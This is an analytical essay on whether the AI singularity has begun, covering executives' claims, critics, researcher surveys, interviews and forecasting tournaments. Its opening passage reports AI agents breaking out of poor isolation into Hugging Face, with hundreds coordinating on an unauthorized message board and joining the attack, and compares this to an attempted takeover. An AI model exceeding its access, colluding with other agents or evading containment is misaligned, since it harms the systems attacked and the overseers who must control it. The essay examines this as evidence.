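Most other commentators blamed OpenAI. Marcus pointed out that a person had started the test and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that the company hadn't isolated the models properly, though other organizations manage to do so all the time. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would also require AI to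 set its own goals and sustain itself. The models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Later findings suggest that poor isolation was only part of the explanation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that the breach unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, and that the main things missing were an ambition to take over and a view of humans as obstacles.

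Barrat is therefore right that people briefly lost control of some AI systems. But this isn't enough for a singularity, because a program needs very little intelligence to escape its makers' control. In 1988 a graduate student released a small program that copied itself across the early internet far faster than intended and disabled thousands of computers, yet it couldn't have improved its own design. The AI breach is worrying evidence about safety, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress.

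### Frozen models and missing definitions

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object that a language model's billions of adjustable numbers are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make it more intelligent, people have to start another training run with new data and tens of thousands of chips. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who stressed the same weakness by comparing current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

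Good's argument requires only that one machine design the next, not that a machine rewrite itself while it runs. A frozen model can help with that design, so the objection that models are frozen is not decisive. Shivam describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which supports Riemer and Peter's other point, that humans start every round of improvement. The main uncertainty is how much longer humans will need to do so.

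Riemer and Peter also argued that machines can't "surpass" people because there is no single scale of intelligence on which to rank both. Neither this nor Pinker's similar argument rules out Good's loop, which requires only a machine skilled at AI research.

Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the singularity, so he tried several definitions himself. People hadn't merged with machines, the age of abundance hadn't come, and people could still switch AI off. Companies that had boasted of replacing employees with AI were quietly hiring again. To judge whether machines outdo the best humans at everything, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including Oscar-quality screenplays, legal briefs without invented cases and Nobel-quality discoveries. He thought AI could do at most two of the ten, and he didn't expect a singularity this decade.

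His complaint about definitions was fair when applied to Musk and Altman in July, but Stripe and Clark later answered it. His count may also be out of date. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems in mathematics, which makes it harder to argue that AI has made no discovery of Nobel quality. Evidence of what AI can't do has gone out of date quickly in 2026. Live Science cited a top score of 30.2 percent in July on ARC-AGI, a test of learning new skills on which people score close to 100. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of the test's newest version, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

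Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, also rejected Altman's claim. He told Business Insider that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived but later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Huang's two positions are compatible, as Hawkins's answer in 2008 showed.

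Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that any point on an exponential curve can look like a turning point, an argument much like Modis's. The feeling that January 1, 2026, was special is therefore weak evidence that it was. Stripe's data are better evidence, but they would have to show that the growth rate itself rose and stayed higher. Seth thought people would be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight.

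Not every academic disagreed with Altman. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026), Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, thought the singularity might have arrived because AI models can solve mathematical problems that humans can't. His argument holds if superhuman results in one field are enough to count as a singularity.

### Preparing to slow down

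In the same two weeks of July, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement on automated AI research. According to Shivam, they asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the development of the most advanced AI, in case automated research begins to build on itself faster than institutions can keep up. They did not ask governments to slow development yet. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, described a coordination problem in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", even if all the companies agree that someone eventually should.

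The signatories treated an intelligence explosion as likely enough to prepare for, but they didn't claim that the singularity had begun. They had little to gain by signing, since a slowdown could hurt their own employers. Their signatures are stronger evidence of serious concern among researchers than a remark on a podcast. But the 1,100 people who signed chose to do so, and their number doesn't show what share of their colleagues agreed.

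Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI does very well.

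Their view explains why 722 mathematics papers can appear in one month while national productivity barely changes. A proof is finished when someone has checked it, but a hospital or tax office that adopts AI has to retrain its staff, change its rules and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Axios also warned that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the companies could take far longer to transform daily life. The argument is less convincing for new organizations, which have no old habits to change, and Stripe's figures suggest that people are founding more of them. It also partly assumes that AI will remain much worse at running a department than at proving theorems. If that changed, organizations that let AI run their departments could quickly overtake the others.

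Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense against AI's risks. This advice is compatible with the researchers' statement, since a government can both prepare a brake and strengthen its hospitals and power grids.

### The declarations against the definitions

Whether the singularity has begun depends on the definition, but some of the definitions are now testable.

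| Definition | State in December 2026 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A large break in long-run trends (Stripe) | Partly met: visible in new one-person firms, barely visible in the whole economy | A lasting jump in national productivity growth |
| Science too fast for people to follow (Clark) | Partly met: true of some mathematics, but not of fields that depend on slow experiments | Many more useful results each year, such as approved drugs |
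| An intelligence explosion (Good) | Partly met: AI does much of the research, but people direct it | AI progress that keeps speeding up without more staff or chips |
| Machines far beyond people in nearly every field | Unmet | Reliable superhuman work in open-ended and physical tasks |
| A future nobody can predict (Vinge) | Unmet | Forecasts for the next year or two that do no better than guesses |
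| People merged with machines (Kurzweil) | Unmet | Implants that make healthy people more intelligent |

Clark's definition comes closest to being met, at least in mathematics. Kahn writes that people will need months, perhaps years, to understand OpenAI's proofs. Mathematicians are already in the position Clark describes, in which machines produce results faster than people can absorb them. Few of the luminaries in 2008 would have expected this so soon. Mathematics is also the field where AI faces the fewest obstacles, because it needs no laboratory.

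Vinge's definition seems further from being met. Altman predicted one of the main developments of 2026 in his essay a year ahead, which would hardly be possible if nobody could see past the horizon. Bostrom compared the crossing to falling into a large black hole, where a traveler passes the point of no return without noticing. If he is right, ordinary life in December 2026 doesn't show that the singularity hasn't begun. His comparison doesn't support the executives' claim that it has begun either, because nobody can observe the crossing.

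On Good's definition, the two sides agree more than the headlines suggest. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing centers. Shortly before the lecture, Clark wrote in the newsletter that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate. He moved the date because of a test of research taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The best model was already well ahead of human experts, and the models' ability had been doubling every three months. Christiano expects much faster progress within the next year or two, and Altman was looking to March 2028. All three therefore put the decisive step in the future, as Russell and Bostrom do.

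In the full definition of the singularity, smarter-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or predict. This has not begun outside a few fields. The declarations are easier to defend as forecasts that the singularity is close.

### Financial interests

Nearly everyone who declared the singularity stood to gain from the idea. Altman and Musk run companies that need enormous investment in AI. When Clark spoke, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, as TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* noted. Stripe's letter justified a large acquisition and argued that being private was a growing advantage in the singularity. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), this meant that Stripe had put off a stock market listing indefinitely. Crowcroft said that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic were talking nonsense "just to keep the hype afloat".

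A speaker's stake in a statement is a reason to give it less weight, but it doesn't make the statement false. If someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the singularity has begun, and that an AI executive would announce it 90 percent of the time if it had and 60 percent of the time if it hadn't, hearing the announcement should raise their estimate only to about 27 percent. The announcement is weak evidence because the executive might well have made it anyway. An executive can still offer strong evidence if outsiders can check it. Mathematicians can check a proof of a famous theorem regardless of who profits from it, whereas readers have to trust Stripe for its sign-up figures.

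Interests also don't predict opinions very well. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, yet Huang called the singularity "made up". Clark asked for rules that would bind his own company, although strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Critics have reputations to defend too, and Marcus has long been known for his skepticism. A speaker's record is often a better guide than their motives. Marcus mentions that Musk promised AGI by 2025, which is a good reason to discount Musk's next date.

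### AGI dates from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to *'It's Soon'*, a report in The Free Press Journal. He proposed a demanding test for AGI, in which engineers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

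Shane Legg went further on November 25, putting the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, Digg reported. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. This is a much lower bar than discovering general relativity, so he and Hassabis may agree about the future even though their dates differ.

Both men work for a company that profits from interest in AI, but Legg's forecast, unlike any of the July declarations, has a deadline and a probability. If people can agree on what counts as Minimal AGI, they will be able to compare the forecast with what has happened by January 1, 2028.

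## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of a defined group can measure how common a view is among the people who build AI, which the executives' declarations and the researchers' July statement do not show. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, ran such surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the newest results came out in September 2026.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

The surveys cover people who recently published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2023 wave in detail in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected about 21,800 authors' names from five conferences and a journal and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, because in a pilot the paid group had responded much more often than the unpaid one. The invitation described the topic only as "the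 future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would have less reason to take part or stay away. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people, or 15 percent, answered.

The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents consider what is feasible, even if no business has adopted it, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. HLMI is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and cost.

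No respondent simply names a date. Half of them give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half give the chance that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve that rises over time. Grace and colleagues then fit a standard curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's points. It gives the chance that HLMI arrives within t years as:

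F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

The number θ stretches the curve along the time axis, k sets how long it stays low before it climbs, and Γ(k) makes the chances add up to 100 percent. With two adjustable numbers, the curve can pass exactly through two of a person's points but usually misses the third. The last step is to average everyone's curves, year by year:

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

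The headline date is the year when P reaches 50 percent. Suppose one researcher is sure HLMI will arrive by 2035, and another is sure it won't arrive before 2100. Their average is 50 percent for every year in between, although neither thinks the chance is 50 percent in any of those years. With thousands of respondents, the average curve rises smoothly, but the date still describes pooled opinion and may be far from what a typical researcher believes.

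In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that some of the curves fitted to respondents' answers distort them. One respondent gave an event a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. This problem is minor compared with the effects of question wording, because more flexible curves barely changed the pooled result.

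### Four waves of dates

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the results of the newest wave. The table's last column covers the separate question of when machines could do every job.

| Wave | Invitations | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 1,600 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
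| Summer 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | About 19,900 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which surveyed researchers expected an even chance of HLMI hardly changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. The expansion from two venues to six in the 2023 survey doesn't explain the shift, because authors from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as the others. By December 2024 respondents put an even chance of HLMI 18 years away, compared with 45 years in 2016.

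The newest answers date from about three months after the first reasoning models came out, long before AI solved any famous open problem in mathematics. Researchers would probably give an earlier date today, but these figures don't show how much earlier.

### The intelligence explosion question

One question addresses the singularity more directly than the questions about dates do. The organizers asked respondents how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technology, including AI itself, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The later answers come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

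| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

Opinion remained split from 2016 to 2023. The share of researchers who found the argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely to be correct went from 29 percent to 33 and back to 29. Only 299 people received this question in 2023, which gives a margin of error of about six points, so the small changes may be due to chance. Over the same seven years, the forecast date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier. Researchers had become more confident that machines would soon outdo people without becoming more confident that an explosion would follow. Hawkins combined the same two views in 2008.

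The wording makes the answers hard to interpret. Because the argument is about what "could" happen, a respondent can accept it and still think an explosion is unlikely. The argument also covers technology as a whole, including factories and clinical trials, so someone who expects runaway progress only in AI software, the version Good's followers mostly defend, might reject it.

Other respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and estimated what would happen next. In 2023, their median estimates were a 20 percent chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress, for example tenfold, within two years and an 80 percent chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. Only the last figure had changed since 2016, when it was 50 percent. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median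 participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. However, the typical respondent thought a tenfold speed-up would probably happen within thirty years of HLMI, and that would be a singularity by Clark's definition.

### Every task and every job

Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. The full automation of jobs should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023 the pooled forecast for full automation was 2116, 69 years after the forecast for HLMI. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 56 years in the newest wave. The organizers assign the two questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should be similar.

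Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differ in ways that may matter. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have led them to give later dates than they would have after reading only the words "every task". Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues undisturbed.

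The researchers' most common guess for the last jobs to be automated was the computing and mathematics category, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and has proved famous theorems. Programmers and mathematicians still have jobs, so the guesses could still prove right, but their work no longer looks especially safe. The researchers may have overestimated the difficulty of the work they knew best.

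The form of the question matters too. The table gives the median raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski compiled.

| What respondents estimated | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents gave different forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depending on whether they were asked for a number of years or a probability, though nothing about AI differed between the two versions of the question. Those asked for a number of years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those asked for a probability gave it only a 30 percent chance by then and didn't reach 50 percent until 40 years out.

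Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and jobs into a single forecast, with a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 at anywhere from 1 to 60 percent. He sensibly recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of a single year. The combined forecast is harder to defend, because it averages two answers that can't both be right.

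Adamczewski also found that the question about tasks gets far more publicity than the one about jobs, so the public mostly hears the earlier date. Changing the wording moved the date by 69 years, while ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress moved it by 13. Any date from these surveys could easily be wrong by decades. The changes between waves are more trustworthy because the organizers kept the wording almost the same, and both dates are now much earlier than they were in 2022.

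### Earlier polls

The organizers of a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41 percent chose more than 50 years and another 41 percent chose never. Hofstadter's estimate of two centuries and Pinker's disbelief were therefore fairly ordinary opinions when IEEE Spectrum asked for them in 2008, though they look extreme now.

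Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published those figures along with their own 2012 and 2013 polls of four groups. They avoided the word "singularity" because it might have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp. Their definition of HLMI was much easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, since it only required a machine to carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

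| Group | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |

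The overall medians were 2040 and 75 percent. Three of the four groups gave dates close to 2050, but people at the AGI conferences made up 42 percent of the sample and pulled the median toward their own earlier date. They attended those conferences because they wanted to build general AI, and they were also the most willing to respond. The 2040 figure therefore mostly reflects their view, not that of experts in general. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence only an even chance within thirty years, which is a better guide to what established researchers thought at the time.

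### Polls from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey that critics of the AI companies often cite. Of the 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds worked at universities, so company researchers had little influence on the result.

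The AAAI answer contains no date, and a researcher who thinks that AGI needs a new idea may expect someone to have that idea next year. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Fifty-two percent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 percent thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since these figures add up to 118 percent, at least 18 percent of the researchers must have held both views.

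The poll also covered recursive self-improvement with little human involvement. About 26 percent thought this already existed, 21 percent expected it within two years, and only 3 percent thought it would never happen. If the 26 percent meant this literally, they were probably wrong, because people at the AI companies still direct the research. They may have meant something looser, such as AI that writes much of the code for the next model. With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be eight or nine points even if the sample were random, so the poll is only a rough indication of how opinion has moved since 2024.

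### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys rarely record why people hold their beliefs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

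Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of them thought it would make every other danger worse and leave regulators too little time to react. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power. These answers are compatible, because a researcher can consider a risk severe and still think it unlikely.

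Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between running experiments and having good ideas for them, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the 25 said the hard part was testing ideas, since a machine can easily produce a thousand proposals but somebody has to recognize the good ones. One doctoral student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize them.

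The clearest division was between companies and universities. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome, and they were more skeptical of explosive growth. To explain the difference, company staff said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which a person who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

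Some of the difference must come from who works where. Participants noted that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. The companies also depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Company researchers have better evidence, since they see new models months before anyone else, but that evidence, or the hope of it, had already persuaded them.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed were worried, but that share can't be generalized to all AI researchers because the sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on it, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. They deliberately included dissenters and don't claim to have measured a consensus. The interviews are most useful for the reasons people gave, which multiple-choice questions would not have brought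 out.

### Who declines to answer

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He called it biased and "a waste of time", and thought that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures. If many skeptics react like this, surveys will overstate how widely experts expect the singularity. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 people who hadn't responded. Three then answered, and the dates they predicted were no later on the whole than other respondents'. This is weak evidence against bias, because the other 25 still didn't respond.

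The AI Impacts surveys have the same nonresponse problem on a larger scale. In 2023, 85 percent of the invited researchers didn't respond. Among those who did, 29 percent found the intelligence explosion argument likely. The share among all invited researchers would be about 89 percent if every nonrespondent agreed and about 4 percent if none did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the six-point margin of error accounts only for chance, not for nonresponse.

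Grace and colleagues looked up public information on a random sample of nonrespondents and compared them with respondents. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely as average to respond. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents who had gone to college in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than others, so a survey with full participation might have produced a slightly earlier date.

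That result and the interviews can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there don't believe in an intelligence explosion, but someone can expect machines to do every task soon without expecting runaway growth. The survey is much better evidence about dates, since it included 624 people who had studied in Asia.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but only about 10 percent of respondents in 2023 said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Few people quit after seeing the questions, and 95 percent of those who answered any of them reached the end. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps one in ten nonrespondents declined because of their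 opinions. She also points to another large survey of AI researchers, from 2025, which had a 4 percent response rate.

These are good reasons to doubt that enthusiasts or alarmists dominate the results. A newer problem is that the leading AI companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the organizers recruit respondents. According to Portfolio, the organizers think the 2024 wave probably underrepresents researchers at those companies. If the division that Field and colleagues describe is general, the surveys are losing the researchers most inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, who also know the most about the newest systems.

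### Whether building AI helps to date it

AI researchers know which methods work and which problems have resisted them, so they should be able to rule out some foolish predictions. But predicting HLMI also requires judgments about investment, chip supply and the pace of future discoveries, and AI research gives little practice in these. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can tell whose probabilities to trust.

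In the 2023 survey, researchers with more citations or more years in the field did not give significantly different forecasts for HLMI, although the groups were small. The researchers also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. When the organizers asked 671 of them how far their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical researcher's, 44 percent answered "not much" and only 10 percent "a lot", even though forecasts ranged from a few years to never.

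Enough time has passed to check a few old predictions. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. The largest group chose more than fifty years, and they were right, since by most definitions no such machine existed in the early 2020s. Many of the others expected one within twenty or fifty years.

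The 2023 respondents made the opposite mistake about mathematics. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which puts the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. An OpenAI model has already solved one of the seven, Navier–Stokes. But the 2023 respondents gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that both surveys covered. Either progress on those tasks had been slower than people expected in 2016, or the respondents hadn't noticed what AI could already do, since the organizers kept tasks on the list even after machines had arguably mastered them.

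Survey forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so moving their dates by a fixed number of years can't correct them. Michie's poll showed AI researchers being too optimistic, but adding a decade or two to the 2023 forecast for mathematics to allow for that optimism would have made it less accurate.

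## Forecasting tournaments and timeline models

Nobody scores the answers to surveys of AI researchers, so respondents lose nothing by being wrong. Forecasting tournaments score predictions, which gives participants a reason to be accurate. Timeline modelers, instead of asking people for a date, state assumptions about chips, staff and research and use them to calculate when AI should reach a given level.

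### From an opinion to a question

An opinion becomes a scorable forecast once it specifies an event, a deadline, a probability and a resolution rule, which states who decides whether the event happened and on what evidence.

Small differences in wording can change how a forecasting question resolves. Several organizations asked about an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. Kalshi's betting market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* set a deadline of January 1, 2026, and named two outside bodies that would verify the result. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required the AI to be open source. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, but neither was open source, so their results did not resolve the Metaculus question.

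The claim "the singularity will occur" has no deadline, probability or resolution rule, and people disagree about what the event is. The table replaces it with three questions that are closer to scorable.

| Question | Part of the idea it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100, will world output in any year be more than 15 percent above its previous record? | Runaway change | Whether machines caused the change, and whether people could follow it |
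| By 2050, will Nick Bostrom say that AGI exists? | Human-level machines | Everything that happens afterward |
| By the end of 2027, will an AI company have AI researchers that it would rather keep than the best human team in the world? | Machines that build their successors | Whether progress then speeds up or stalls |

The comparison with the previous record is sensible because it stops a recovery from a deep recession from counting as explosive growth. The Bostrom question depends on one person's judgment, but his answer will be public. The question about AI researchers is the closest to Good's argument and the hardest to resolve, since outsiders can't observe what a company would prefer. None of the three captures Vinge's idea that the future becomes unknowable. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) similarly criticizes tournaments in general because their clear-cut questions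 don't represent the messiness of real situations.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The questions about Bostrom and world output come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is impressive, but their record covers much shorter periods than a forecast for 2050 would.

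Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Later the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most people spent dozens of hours on the process. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that nobody could score for decades, participants also predicted what other groups would say, which gave them some reason to think hard about the answer.

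Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that expert knowledge and forecasting skill failed to produce the intended agreement. The disagreement was greatest on AI, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
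| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Even chance of an AI that passes four set tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| World output jumps more than 15% above its record before 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |

Superforecasters thought AGI would probably arrive this century but gave explosive economic growth less than a 3 percent chance. The experts considered such growth much more likely, though still far less likely than AGI. Both groups therefore leaned toward Hawkins's 2008 position that there would be human-level machines without a runaway.

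Only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and just five of those experts specialized in the subject. Definitions mattered as much here as in the surveys. In a questionnaire after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave AGI a median chance of only 13 percent by 2070, although those who had answered the Bostrom question gave it 20.5 percent by 2050. The questionnaire defined AGI more strictly, requiring cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that transforms the world to a similar degree.

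Forecasters with good records can also disagree widely. Hadshar cites a January 2023 forecast in which Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave a 31 percent chance of AGI by 2030. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, which is probably easier than convincing Bostrom. That may explain some of the gap between 31 percent and 1 percent, but surely not all of it.

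### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. When there are several questions, the organizers average the scores.

Because the score squares the error, forecasters can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10 percent chance. Saying 10 percent gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying 0 to sound confident gives 0.10, and saying 30 percent to seem cautious gives 0.13.

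The tournament's best-known miss was the Olympiad gold medal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a check of the tournament's near-term questions, superforecasters had given the July 2025 result a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. The scores are:

- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
- specialists: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both are dreadful. If AI had fallen short, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.0005 and 0.007, close to perfect.

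One question can't show that a forecaster is bad, though. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so a well-calibrated person who often says 2.3 percent should see the event happen about once in 43 times. The result does favor the specialists a little, because they had thought it 3.7 times as likely. A reader who began with no preference between the two probabilities should now put about 79 percent on the specialists'. If AI had failed in 2025, the reader would have moved slightly the other way.

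Language models also did better than expected on three other tests, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Across all four outcomes, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and specialists 24.6 percent. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a one-in-32,000 coincidence.

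### What the tournament's accuracy check found

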